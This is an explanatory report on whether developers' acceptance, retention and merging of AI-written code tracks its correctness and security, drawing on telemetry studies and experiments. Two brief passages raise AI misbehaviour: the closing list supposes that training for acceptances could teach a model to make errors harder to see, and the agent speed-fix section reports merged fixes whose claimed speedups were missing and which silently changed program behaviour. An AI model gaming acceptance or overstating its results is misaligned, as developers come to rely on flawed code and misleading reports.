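# Whether Developers' Acceptance of AI Code Tracks Correctness and Security

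## What acceptance, retention and correctness measure

AI coding assistants are programs that use a large language model, a neural network trained on text and code, to write or change source code for developers. The first widely used ones, including GitHub Copilot, complete the line or block that the developer is typing. Newer ones also work as coding agents, which edit files, run commands and test their work over many steps to complete a task the developer describes. Both kinds produce telemetry, an automatic record of what users do. Vendors use it to measure how much of the proposed code developers accept and how much they keep, and they use these measurements to evaluate their models and sometimes to train them.

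Counts of how much AI code developers accept and keep are easy to collect and come from real work. Checking whether code is correct or secure takes far longer. The counts could conveniently stand in for those checks if the code developers accept and keep were also more correct and more secure. Whether it is depends partly on how these terms are defined, and vendors and researchers don't all define them the same way.

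### From suggestion to commit

In autocomplete, when the developer pauses, a plug-in in the editor checks whether it is a good time to offer a suggestion. If so, it sends the code around the cursor to the model and shows the reply as grey text, unless the developer has moved on by then. The developer can accept the suggestion by pressing Tab, which inserts it in the file, or dismiss it by pressing Escape, moving the cursor or typing something else. After accepting, the developer may edit the code, delete it or leave it alone, and at some point commits the changes, which records them in the project's history.

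In a study at JetBrains, a company that makes code editors, 31% of requests to the code completion model ended in a visible suggestion, and users accepted 31% of those (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026, *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*). About one in ten generated completions therefore entered a file.

With a coding agent, the edits are made before the developer judges them. According to Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*, the VS Code guide as it stood in November 2026, the Copilot agent saves its edits to disk, and the program already runs with them when the developer chooses Keep or Undo. The developer can make that choice for a single change, a file or everything at once. Staging the files, the step before a commit, keeps the edits automatically. Edits that the agent makes through terminal commands do not appear in the list of changes to review. An older Microsoft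 guide, *Reviewing and controlling agent changes*, gives the example of a file with nine correct changes and one wrong one, where the developer should undo only the wrong one. It also recommends accepting everything at once for developers who trust the output, which in this example would keep the error.

Agents that run on a remote machine deliver a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a batch of changes into the shared code. Accepting their work means merging it. "Accepting" can therefore mean anything from taking half a second to press Tab on half a line to deciding to merge changes to forty files.

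Some telemetry records no acceptances for an agent's edits. GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics* explains that Copilot's agent does not wait for the user to accept each suggestion, and gives a sample record with 345 agent edits, 2,342 lines added, 947 lines deleted, and zero acceptances.

### What each count includes

| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | suggestions the developer accepts | suggestions shown |
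| Cancel rate | suggestions the developer actively dismisses | suggestions shown |
| Retention | accepted or generated code still present at a later point | all accepted or generated code |
| Ratio of completed code | characters that completion inserts | all characters written |
| Merge rate | pull requests merged | pull requests opened |
| Wrongly accepted share | accepted suggestions that are incorrect or insecure | all accepted suggestions |

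Telemetry supplies everything in the table except the last row, which requires someone to check the code.

Acceptance rate is the oldest and most quoted of these measures. *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity*, a study of Copilot users in early 2022, reported a rate of 27%, and the JetBrains figure is close to that. GitHub's *About Copilot usage metrics* presents acceptance rate as a guide to whether suggestions are "relevant and trusted", a more careful claim than saying they are correct. A developer may knowingly accept flawed code because it makes a good template, and the 2022 Copilot study argues that such a suggestion can be more useful than a correct but obvious line. Developers also reject code that has nothing wrong with it. When de Moor and colleagues manually reviewed cases their classifier had misjudged, they found that the user's choice was often a matter of personal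 taste.

Acceptance rates depend heavily on what counts as an acceptance. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, logged 55 students in a university programming course as they worked with Clover, a research tool that suggests one line at a time. They count a suggestion as accepted if the student presses Tab and leaves it alone, or types it out by hand. They count pressing Tab and editing straight afterwards as a rejection, whereas JetBrains counts every press of Tab as an acceptance. The average student accepted 18.4 suggestions under Clover's rule, edited 17.7 immediately after pressing Tab, deleted 0.6 and ignored 36.3. On those averages, the acceptance rate is about 25% by Clover's rule and a little under 50% by the JetBrains rule. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics* counts a click on the Copy button beside a block of code as an acceptance, but not copying the same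 block with Ctrl+C.

The acceptance rate also depends on which suggestions the product shows. De Moor and colleagues tested a filter that hides suggestions the user would probably reject. Acceptance was 33% to 48% higher in relative terms for users with the filter than for those without it, depending on the programming language. The ratio of completed code was 10% to 14% lower, though this difference was not statistically significant. Part of the gain in acceptance may reflect better suggestions, since the filter also removed code that would not compile, but the underlying language model had not improved.

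*The Golden Metrics*, an undated post by Nick for the assistant maker Codeium, gives another case. About a third of an assistant's opportunities to suggest code come in the middle of a line, where users accept less often, so a vendor can raise its acceptance rate by offering no suggestions there. Codeium was selling a rival to Copilot and had an interest in making this argument, but the arithmetic is sound. The post prefers a metric called characters per opportunity, which multiplies the acceptance rate by how often the assistant attempts a suggestion, how often the attempt reaches the screen and how long the accepted text is. This metric accounts for withheld suggestions but still doesn't measure whether the code works.

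Cancel rate is meant to measure annoyance. JetBrains counts pressing Escape, clicking elsewhere and moving the cursor as cancelling, but not continuing to type. That omission is large if other users behave like Clover's students, who ignored about half of the suggestions they saw, though Clover also counts clicking elsewhere as ignoring. The ratio of completed code measures volume, so one long wrong block raises it more than several short correct ones, and the block still counts if the developer later deletes it.

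Retention measures whether code stays in place after a developer accepts it. The 2022 Copilot study checked accepted suggestions after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds and recorded whether each was unchanged or "mostly unchanged". A suggestion was "mostly unchanged" if the number of single-character changes needed to turn it into the later version was at most a third of its length. The rationale was that a developer who accepts a suggestion that turns out to be wrong spends time both reading and removing it.

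The makers of the code editor Cursor use a similar measure for agents. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz define a "Keep Rate" as the fraction of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the codebase after fixed intervals. They treat manual corrections as a sign that the first attempt was poor. They also use a language model to read the user's next message, since a request for the next feature suggests success and a pasted error report suggests failure.

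Anthropic keeps two counts for its agent Claude Code. One is the number of lines that users accept, without subtracting later deletions. The other is the number of lines in merged pull requests that match what the agent wrote in the weeks around the merge, excluding any code that developers have rewritten by more than 20%.

Developers can delete code for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as a change of plan, or keep it because nobody noticed a mistake. Anthropic's count excludes code that was rewritten by more than 20%, whether the rewrite fixed a bug or tidied some names. Ten minutes is usually much too short for anyone to find a security flaw, although it is long enough for a developer to hit a crash.

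Merge rate measures how often developers accept whole pull requests. Cursor reported that in June 2026 about two-thirds of the pull requests from one-turn conversations with its cloud agents were merged, against 59% for conversations of twelve turns or more. Longer conversations were also far more likely to produce a pull request, so the two rates cover different kinds of work and provide little evidence about which code was better.

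### How researchers measure correctness and security

Code is functionally correct when it does what its author intended. Intentions are hard to inspect, so researchers mostly rely on tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The task in Hutchison and colleagues' study came with 26 tests, and 22 of the 55 students passed all of them. The study scored students by the number of tests they passed, so a student who passed 25 would get almost full marks, although an all-or-nothing rule would count the same program as incorrect.

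Tests can pass incorrect code and fail correct code. A function that computes an average but crashes on an empty list will pass if no test uses an empty list. A correct program will fail a test that expects a particular error message the task never specified. If one agent writes both the code and the tests, it can misread the task the same way in both, and the tests will pass anyway. Autocomplete suggestions are harder to test because half a line of code cannot run. A researcher has to finish the program first, so the result depends partly on who wrote the rest.

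A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make software do something it should not. In SQL injection, for example, a program inserts text from a web form directly into a database command, so an attacker can enter a command instead of a name. The program still works for ordinary names, so it can pass every ordinary test. Conversely, a function that does nothing has no injection flaw, so a security score means little unless the study also checked that the code does its job.

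Static analysis checks code for known error patterns without running it. To find an injection flaw, the tool traces text from a form to the database command and raises an alert if nothing along the way makes the text safe. It gives a false alarm when it does not recognise a function that makes the text safe. It also misses flaws that have no recognisable pattern. For example, if a shop's website shows any invoice to any logged-in customer, every line of code may look normal, and only someone who knows that customers should see just their own invoices would spot the flaw.

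An expert reviewer can spot that, but expert time is expensive, so samples tend to be small. Reviewers also overlook things and disagree with each other, so a careful study has at least two people read each sample. It also hides the code's origin, because reviewers may judge more harshly or more kindly when they know an AI wrote it. The strongest evidence of a vulnerability is an attack that works, but a failed attack doesn't rule out other attacks.

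Accepting a suggestion is a sort of very quick review by one person. Clover's students took an average of 12.2 seconds between seeing a suggestion and their next action, counting the suggestions they ignored.

Companies sometimes use what happens to code after it is accepted as a proxy for its quality. Cursor has described a study that looked at how often teams reverted merged pull requests and how often they had to fix bugs. These rates measure correctness more directly than acceptance does, but they reflect only the errors that somebody found.

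### Three meanings of "tracks"

The claim that acceptance tracks quality can refer to suggestions, assistants or developers. For suggestions, it means that the ones developers accept are more often correct than the ones they reject. For assistants, it means that the product with the higher acceptance rate writes better code. For developers, it means that people who accept more suggestions end up with better programs. Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence of another, but one can be true while another is false.

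An invented example shows how. Assistant A is correct 60% of the time, and its users accept 45% of its correct suggestions and 15% of its wrong ones. Assistant B is correct only 50% of the time, but its errors are harder to see, so users accept 45% of its correct suggestions and 30% of its wrong ones. For every 100 suggestions shown:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestions accepted | 27 | 22.5 |
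| Wrong suggestions accepted | 6 | 15 |
| Acceptance rate | 33% | 37.5% |
| Wrongly accepted share | 18% | 40% |

In general, if an assistant is correct with probability *p*, and users accept a share *a* of its correct suggestions and a share *b* of its wrong ones, then

acceptance rate = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

wrongly accepted share = (1 − *p*)*b* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*]

For both assistants, accepted suggestions are correct more often than suggestions overall (82% against 60% for A, and 60% against 50% for B). But B has a higher acceptance rate than A, even though it gives its users a smaller amount of correct code and more than twice as much wrong code. Telemetry that records only accepts and rejects would therefore make B look like the better assistant.

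The ranking is wrong entirely because of *b*. If users had caught B's errors as often as they caught A's, B's acceptance rate would have been 30% and the ranking would have been correct. Acceptance is a fair way to compare two assistants if their mistakes are equally easy to see and their users are equally willing to take correct code, but it is misleading when the weaker assistant's mistakes are more plausible. If users cannot tell right from wrong at all, *a* equals *b*, and accepted code is wrong exactly as often as generated code. The same formulas hold with "secure" in place of "correct".

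Two other developers using assistant A could have nearly the same acceptance rate but accept very different shares of wrong code. One accepts 90% of the correct suggestions and 10% of the wrong ones, which gives an acceptance rate of 58%, and 7% of the accepted code is wrong. The other accepts 60% of all suggestions without reading them, and 40% of the accepted code is wrong.

Developers differ in how readily they accept AI suggestions. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to come from developers and projects that had accepted more in the past. Cursor suggests that some developers accept more agent changes because they are more confident that they can judge the code or because they give the agent better-defined tasks. Either could be associated with better programs even if accepting more changes did not cause the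 improvement. Acceptance also varies over the week. American Copilot users in early 2022 accepted 21.2% of suggestions during working hours and 23.5% at weekends, with the same model throughout.

Hutchison and colleagues compared the share of suggestions that each of 55 students accepted by pressing Tab with the number of tests passed. The correlation was −0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is too small to distinguish from no relation in a sample this size.

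## Three views of what acceptance shows

In the invented comparison of assistants A and B, the ranking depended on how often users accepted wrong code. Vendors and researchers make different assumptions about this, often without stating them, because they have different ideas of why developers accept suggestions. The correctness view is that developers accept code because it is correct. The effort view is that they accept it when it saves them work, even if it needs fixing. The visibility view, which is more pessimistic, is that they accept it when they can't see anything wrong with it. Few people hold only one of these views, and some of the best evidence for one comes from people who lean towards another.

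### The correctness view

Wrong code usually causes problems for the developer who accepted it. If a suggestion calls a function that doesn't exist, the editor underlines it or the program fails to compile. If the program crashes on its first run, the developer has to find out why. Developers also get a lot of practice at judging suggestions. According to Nick, a developer sees hundreds of autocomplete suggestions a day, so anyone who accepted them indiscriminately would soon regret it.

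In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, an undated post about Cursor's autocomplete, Cursor engineers Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain take a low acceptance rate to mean "too many incorrect suggestions". This assumption matters because Cursor also uses acceptances to train the model. But they add that the code so far sometimes doesn't determine what the developer will do next, so even a perfect model would have to guess. An "incorrect" suggestion in this sense might pass every test but not be what the developer wanted.

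If the correctness view is right, removing errors from an assistant's suggestions or giving it a better model should raise its acceptance rate. Developers should also accept the same assistant's correct suggestions much more often than its wrong ones.

*ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (Tabachnyk and Nikolov, 2022) describes a check that Google added to its internal completion tool. The check looks up whether the functions and variables in a suggestion exist and fit together, and hides suggestions that would not compile. In Go, about 8% of suggestions had compilation errors, and the check caught 80% of them. Over the first six weeks, the acceptance rate for single-line completions improved 1.9-fold, compared with 1.3-fold in languages without the check.

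That rise is much too large to come from hiding suggestions alone. In Go, the check removed about 6% of suggestions. Even if developers would have rejected all of them, removing them could raise the acceptance rate by only about 7% in relative terms. Tabachnyk and Nikolov presume that developers came to trust the tool more. This fits the correctness view, since developers apparently noticed the errors and responded when they became rarer. It is also slightly worrying, because developers who trust a tool more may miss more of the remaining errors. Google did not choose the languages at random, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference the check caused.

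Some evidence suggests that better models raise acceptance too. Nick reports that the acceptance rate rose by several percentage points when Codeium ran an A/B test of a model with 60% more parameters. At Google, the rate was 25% for single-line and 34% for multi-line completions in 2022. It later reached 37%, which Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* attributes partly to larger models with better coding abilities. Google changed other parts of the product in the meantime, so the Codeium test better isolates the model's effect. Neither company reported whether the additional accepted code was correct.

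### How programmers value code that fails its tests

Dibia, Fourney and colleagues compared test results with programmers' opinions of the same code in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (2022). They recruited 49 professional programmers at a large technology company and analysed the answers of 46, excluding three who answered unusually fast and did worse than chance. The tasks came from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, each with tests and a handwritten solution. Two versions of CodeGen and three of OpenAI's Codex generated the code. These 2022 models were far weaker than current ones.

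For each task, a participant saw the problem, its tests, the handwritten solution and one model's attempt. They first judged whether the two pieces of code did the same thing, without knowing which came from the model. After learning which was which, they rated the usefulness of the model's code from 1 (they would not even want to see it) to 5 (they would definitely accept it as a starting point). Finally, they estimated the effort needed to correct it. This produced 552 ratings of 290 pieces of code.

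| | Rated at least "somewhat useful" | Rated lower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 75 | 2 | 77 |
| Failed the tests | 90 | 123 | 213 |

The correlation between passing the tests and programmers' ratings of the code's value was 0.62. Programmers almost always valued code that passed, as the correctness view implies, but they also saw some use in 42% of the code that failed. For example, a function meant to count even and odd digits failed its tests because it lacked a call to remove the minus sign from negative numbers, which anyone who noticed the error could fix in seconds.

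Participants' estimates of effort support the same conclusion. Their ratings of the code's value correlated at 0.94 with how little work it seemed to need and at 0.87 with how accurate it seemed. The difference is small but statistically significant. Programmers in this study seem to have cared about correctness largely because incorrect code takes work to fix.

If programmers accepted exactly the code they rated useful, they would accept 165 of the 290 pieces, and 90 of those (55%) would fail their tests. That share depends heavily on how weak the models were. If a model passed the tests 90% of the time and programmers responded to passing and failing code as they did here, only about 5% of the accepted code would fail. Even models fast enough to suggest code as programmers type now do about that well on similar problems. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub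 Copilot* (2026) reports that the company's new model passed the tests on 94% of single-line and 82% of multi-line completion tasks adapted from HumanEval.

The choice of problems also affected the numbers. Dibia and colleagues wanted to know what happens when tests and appearance disagree, so they used a stratified sample, drawing equally from three groups of problems. In the first group, the strongest model's code passed the tests but looked unlike the handwritten solution. In the second, it failed but looked similar. In the third, the tests and the similarity score agreed. The first two groups made up about 30% of the problems for that model but two-thirds of the sample. The study therefore had an unusually large number of near misses, the failures most likely to seem useful. The 42% figure is probably too high for ordinary use, and the correlation of 0.62 does not carry over to it either.

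A more basic limitation is that the participants saw a correct solution and the tests, so they could tell what was wrong with the code and how much work it would take to fix. Someone deciding whether to accept a suggestion has neither. The study therefore measures how much programmers value code they know is flawed, and it can't show how often they accept a flaw without noticing. The participants also didn't accept any code, unlike those in RealHumanEval, a later experiment in which programmers wrote code with working assistants.

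### The effort view

Accepting code that you know to be wrong can be a sensible choice. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, set out the reasoning as a sum of expected times. Let *V* be the time it takes to check a suggestion, *E* the time to edit it after accepting, *W* the time to write the code by hand after rejecting, and *P* the probability of accepting. Then

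expected time with the suggestion = *V* + *P* × *E* + (1 − *P*) × *W*

Suppose a developer needs 60 seconds to write a function by hand, 5 seconds to check a flawed AI suggestion for it and 15 seconds to repair that suggestion. A developer who accepts the suggestion finishes in 20 seconds, and one who rejects it after checking finishes in 65. Whether the suggestion passes its tests affects the decision only by changing the repair time. A correct suggestion may not be worth accepting if it takes longer to understand than the function takes to write by hand.

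The same model gives a rule for when an assistant should interrupt. Leaving aside the delay while the model generates its answer, a suggestion saves time on average only if

*P* > *V* / (*W* − *E*)

In the example, the threshold is 5/45, or about 11%. An assistant that follows this rule will show many suggestions that developers reject, so even an ideal assistant could have a low acceptance rate.

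On the effort view, acceptance measures convenience. Even if the quality of the code stays the same, acceptance should rise when suggestions arrive at a good moment, when they are easy to check, and when the developer wants help. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) noted an acceptance rate of 27% for Copilot and 10% for IntelliCode Compose, an earlier Microsoft system, and suggested that the kinds of completion offered or the interface design explained the gap.

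Microsoft's 2026 work on Copilot separates the effect of the model from that of its presentation more cleanly, at least for dismissals. When Microsoft replaced two older models with a new one, users dismissed 12% more suggestions. In another experiment against the same older models, Microsoft combined the new model with four changes to how the editor handled suggestions. Dismissals fell by 10%, though the drop was not significant after correcting for the number of metrics. With the model held fixed, stopping ignored suggestions from reappearing in a different form reduced dismissals by 22%. The number of accepted suggestions did not change significantly in either comparison with the older models, so presentation had a much clearer effect on dismissals than on acceptance.

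### Predicting acceptance without checking the code

If acceptance depends heavily on context and habit, vendors should be able to predict it without knowing whether the code is correct. They have done so for years. Jackson and colleagues recount that in 2022 Parth Thakkar found a small statistical model inside Copilot. The model used 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion. If its score fell below 15%, Copilot showed no suggestion.

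*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, by a team at Beihang University, provides the most detailed recent evidence. The team analysed about 66,000 suggestions made to 113 developers on 12 projects at a large technology company over six months. Besides past acceptance by the developer and the project, acceptance was associated with longer gaps between suggestions, less existing code in the project's files and older versions of the editor. The suggestion's length and its similarity to the preceding code made no notable difference.

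The team then trained a small neural network on the earliest 80% of the records and tested it on the rest. It predicted the developer's choice correctly 97.3% of the time, but predicting rejection every time would have scored about 90%, because developers rejected about nine in ten suggestions in the test data. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, where guessing would score 50%, the network still scored 92.2%.

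None of the inputs measured whether the code worked. The most useful input was the editor version, and removing it lowered accuracy by 7.4 percentage points on the original mix of suggestions. The developer's own acceptance rate over the previous week came second, at 6.5 points. The company would not disclose which language model produced which suggestion, but it confirmed that newer editors generally came with newer models. It attributed the lower acceptance in newer versions to the models' training data, which had fallen behind changes in the code libraries and made the suggestions less relevant. If that explanation is right, the best predictor in a study about habit and context is partly a measure of quality.

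In a smaller study, *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) put a filter of this kind into use in an assistant at their own research centre. Before the language model wrote anything, the filter estimated how likely the developer was to accept a suggestion, based on typing speed, pauses, undo commands, error counts and similar signals. If the estimate was 10% or less, the assistant made no suggestion. The developer's recent record of accepting suggestions influenced the estimate most. Fast, steady typing and frequent use of help functions made acceptance less likely.

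| | Before the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion requests | 2,319 | 2,190 |
| Blocked by the filter | 0 | 768 |
| Sent to the model | 2,319 | 1,422 |
| Accepted | 427 | 486 |
| Acceptance rate | 18.4% | 34.2% |

The acceptance rate nearly doubled with no change to the language model. Blocking suggestions that developers would have rejected can't account for the whole increase. The filter blocked 35% of requests, and even if developers would have rejected every blocked suggestion, the rate would have risen only to about 28%. Al Awad and colleagues' figures for the filter's accuracy imply about 27%. Developers also accepted more suggestions in total, from fewer requests. Perhaps fewer interruptions made them more receptive, or they had become used to the tool or moved on to easier tasks. The study compared two periods instead of assigning people at random, and only nine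 developers used the assistant regularly.

### Why predictable habits leave room for quality

Developers' past acceptance rates and behaviour can predict what they will accept, without any examination of the code, even if its quality affects their decisions. These studies therefore don't show that developers barely look at the code. A past acceptance rate partly records how good the suggestions were for that person's language, project and type of work. If the assistant writes good Python and poor Fortran, the Python programmer will have the higher rate both last week and this week because the suggestions are better. Behaviour can also reflect the quality of the suggestions. Someone who keeps undoing edits in a file full of errors may be working on a hard problem, where the model's suggestions are also worse.

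A better test is how much information about the suggestion improves predictions of whether a programmer will accept it. Mozannar and colleagues tested this with two weeks of records from 535 Copilot users at Microsoft in 2022. They scored their model by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen accepted suggestion above a randomly chosen rejected one, where guessing gives 0.5. The score was 0.631 without information about the suggestion and 0.780 with it. Adding the programmer's identity raised it only to 0.795. Information about the suggestion therefore improved the predictions a lot, while identity added little beyond the other inputs, such as the programmer's last five actions.

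The JetBrains experiments suggest the same. The filter that raised acceptance by a third to a half could examine the finished suggestion. De Moor and colleagues also tested a model used to decide whether to request a suggestion, based on signals such as typing speed. Adding it to the filter raised the acceptance rate by only 2.7% in relative terms.

But Mozannar and colleagues used a suggestion's length, its wording, the model's confidence and the output of a code parser. Nobody ran the code, so these signals don't directly measure whether it was correct. A short suggestion that closes a bracket could score highly because it is easy to check. Telemetry also misses a good deal. In a smaller study, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled what they had been doing when each suggestion appeared, such as thinking or looking something up. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of the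 predictions from 62% to 84%.

*A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) describes two reasons for a rejection: the model couldn't produce a good suggestion, or the developer didn't want one. The paper predicts considerable overlap between them. That seems the right reading of the evidence on autocomplete. Habit and timing affect acceptance, and quality probably does too, but a record of accepts and rejects can't show how much each contributes.

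### Who opened the pull request

*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that facts about the submitter were the strongest predictors of whether a pull request was merged, for both humans and coding agents. The odds of merging an agent's pull request were about 5,400 times higher when the same person contributed and merged it. The same person did both for 78% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 58% of merged human ones. Much of the merge rate therefore reflects people accepting work they submitted themselves.

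*Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether a pull request will be accepted at the time it is opened, before reviewer comments or automatic test results exist. The best models scored above 0.95 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed acceptances and false predictions of acceptance, and the clarity of the pull request's text was among the most influential inputs. This is weak evidence that reviewers overlook quality, because F1 can be high when most pull requests are accepted, and a clear description may well accompany good code.

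The reasons for rejection are more informative. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests from agents by hand. Of these, 126 (36%) had a visible technical failure, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 110 (31%) were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplication or inactivity, and 117 (33%) had no visible reason. Some of the unexplained rejections may have been for bad code, but a company that counted every rejection as an error would be wrong about at least 31% of them.

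### The visibility view

In Mozannar and colleagues' formula, the developer counts the repairs they expect to make. A flaw they don't notice adds nothing to that estimate, so it can't influence their decision to accept the code, even though they or someone else may later spend hours fixing it. The visibility view builds on this point. It holds that developers reject code for faults they notice when they read or run it, and accept other faults at about the rate the model produces them.

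On this view, acceptance should track some kinds of quality well and others hardly at all. A crash on ordinary input is easy to see, but an SQL injection flaw causes no trouble until someone exploits it. Developers who reject all code that crashes may therefore still accept vulnerable code as readily as secure code. They could even accept insecure code more often. For example, when a program can't connect to a server because a security certificate is invalid, turning off the certificate check makes the error disappear, while a secure fix may leave the developer with more work.

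Several researchers who study acceptance allow for this possibility. Dibia and colleagues point out that functionally correct code may contain vulnerabilities, and *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* warns that completions that seem helpful can harm software quality. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing it for agents, though it examines speed, not security. Speed is a useful test case because reviewers can rarely tell from reading a change how much faster it makes a program, and finding out requires repeated measurements under controlled conditions.

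One study examined 1,262 fixes that six coding agents proposed to make open-source software faster. Maintainers merged 57% of those they had decided on. An agent with a good track record in a project had 70% of its fixes merged, compared with 31% to 37% for agents without one. Merged and rejected fixes did not detectably differ in the type of problem they addressed or in the descriptions, tests or measurements that came with them. However, merged fixes deleted a larger share of the lines they changed, which a reviewer can see at a glance.

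Qi and colleagues then ran 30 merged fixes themselves. Eighteen delivered the speedup the agent had claimed, three delivered a smaller one, and nine made no significant difference or made things slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs the tests didn't cover. Some of those changes may be harmless, but nothing suggests the maintainers knew about them. All 30 fixes included changes to tests, which only 37% of the agents' fixes did, so they were unlikely to be the most careless ones.

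Only six of the 23 rejected fixes that the researchers managed to run lived up to their claims. The researchers chose these fixes differently from the accepted ones (the rejected fixes all reported a measurement) and checked them in a rougher pilot with three runs each. The result therefore can't be compared with the 18 out of 30 for accepted fixes to judge whether maintainers can tell good fixes from bad.

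In one of the merged fixes, the agent Devin reported that it had cut a slow function in Cal.com, a scheduling program, from about 6 seconds to about 70 milliseconds, and added a test of the function's speed. Three minutes later a maintainer asked for a stricter time limit in the test. A second maintainer approved the change, and it was merged 1.1 hours after Devin had proposed it. Nobody reported repeating the measurement. The maintainers engaged with the evidence, and the test gave them some protection, but they had to take the claimed speed-up largely on trust.

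Microsoft's experience with Copilot suggests that telemetry can miss errors users can see, which counts against a simple version of the visibility view. During development of the new model, the team's own testers noticed that it sometimes wrote the right code a line or more away from where it belonged. Misplaced code is easy to see, but the online experiments, which counted accepted, dismissed and retained code, had not detected the problem. The error may have been too rare to shift an average, or users may have accepted the code and moved it, as the effort view would suggest.

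Which flaws developers can see also depends on their tools. Google's compile check dealt with one kind of error before developers saw it, and a static analysis warning next to a suggestion can reveal a vulnerability they would otherwise miss. Under the visibility view, acceptance could therefore become a better guide to security as tools expose more flaws. The need for such tools is harder to explain under the correctness view.

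### Where the views part

- If the correctness view is right, the assistant with the higher acceptance rate writes better code, whereas on the other two views it may only have better timing or less obvious errors.
- The effort view allows developers to accept wrong code knowingly and repair it, while the visibility view holds that they mostly accept it because they haven't noticed.
- Running the code should expose most errors according to the correctness view, but only those triggered by the inputs somebody tries according to the visibility view.
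- Developers should turn down insecure suggestions more often than secure ones if the correctness view extends to security, and about equally often if the visibility view is right.
- Code that survives for months should be better than code that developers delete on the correctness view, whereas on the effort view it may merely be code that nobody had a reason to change.
- Satisfaction and trust should rise with measured quality on the correctness view, with convenience on the effort view, and with apparent quality on the visibility view.
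- Training an assistant to win acceptances should make its code more correct on the correctness view, but on the visibility view it could also teach the model to produce errors that are harder to see.

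## Whether higher acceptance marks the better assistant

If acceptance tracks correctness, the assistant whose suggestions developers accept most often should also help them most to write working code. Testing this requires several assistants, similar users for each, and a check on the finished programs. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with all three in *The RealHumanEval*. This is a different study from the 2023 one on when to show a suggestion, which has the same first author.

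### An experiment with hidden tests

The 243 participants, mostly computer science students, had 35 minutes to solve as many Python tasks as they could in a web editor. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without an assistant, with autocomplete from one of three models, or with a chat assistant based on one of the same three. They later added an eighth group, not randomly assigned, that used a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. The three main models, all far weaker than current models, were CodeLlama-7b, the larger CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5, listed from lowest to highest HumanEval score.

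The 17 tasks included algorithmic problems, changes to existing code and manipulation of data tables. An assistant received the task description only if the participant typed it in. A task counted as complete once the code passed tests hidden from the participant. In total, participants worked on 888 tasks, saw 5,204 autocomplete suggestions and accepted 11.3% of them.

| Model | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied from | Time per task compared with no assistant |
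|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 29% | 10 seconds more |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 27% | 64 seconds less |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 35% | 78 seconds less |

GPT-3.5 came first on every measure, but acceptance and time saved ranked the two CodeLlama models in opposite orders. People without an assistant took 400 seconds per task on average. The larger CodeLlama saved participants about a minute per task and the smaller one saved them no time, yet they accepted less from the larger one and rated it less helpful, at 3.3 out of 10 against 4.2.

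The evidence for this reversal is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The gap in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.19, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five). Only GPT-3.5's time saving over having no assistant was statistically significant (*p* = 0.04, against 0.12 for CodeLlama-34b). The result is firmer in a direct comparison of the two CodeLlama chat assistants, where people with the larger model finished tasks 22.8% faster (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%) but copied code from its replies no more often. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that users can accept no more code from a better assistant than from a worse one, and weaker evidence that they can accept less.

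Acceptance rates also exaggerated the difference between two models. Participants accepted GPT-3.5's suggestions three times as often as CodeLlama-34b's (*p* < 0.001), but GPT-3.5 saved only 14 seconds more per task. Among chat users, GPT-3.5's speed advantage was 8.3%, with a confidence interval from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster.

The acceptance rates come from autocomplete alone, but the times in the table combine autocomplete and chat. Mozannar and colleagues pooled the autocomplete and chat versions of each model because they got about 30 people per group instead of the 50 they had hoped for. They report that people also worked faster with better models when autocomplete and chat were analyzed separately, but those groups are small.

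Participants' comments suggest why they took so little from CodeLlama-34b. Among its autocomplete users, 54% of responses mentioned a lack of context, compared with 32% for CodeLlama-7b and 28% for GPT-3.5. Some suggestions were unrelated to the code above them or were in the wrong programming language. In chat, participants complained about slow replies, which took about 10 seconds, twice as long as the other two models took. Ignoring a slow reply has nothing to do with whether its code works. But rejecting code in the wrong language is a sound judgement of quality, so part of the low acceptance rate may reflect a weakness that HumanEval doesn't measure.

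Acceptance depended at least as much on whether the person wanted help as on the model. Participants were 3 to 10 times as likely to accept a suggestion they had requested with a keyboard shortcut as one that appeared automatically. Among requested suggestions, they even seemed to prefer CodeLlama-34b to CodeLlama-7b. This fits the effort view. People may have turned down usable code from the better model, though nobody checked the individual suggestions. Acceptance would then have been misleading for a different reason than in the invented comparison of assistants A and B, where users overlooked more of B's errors.

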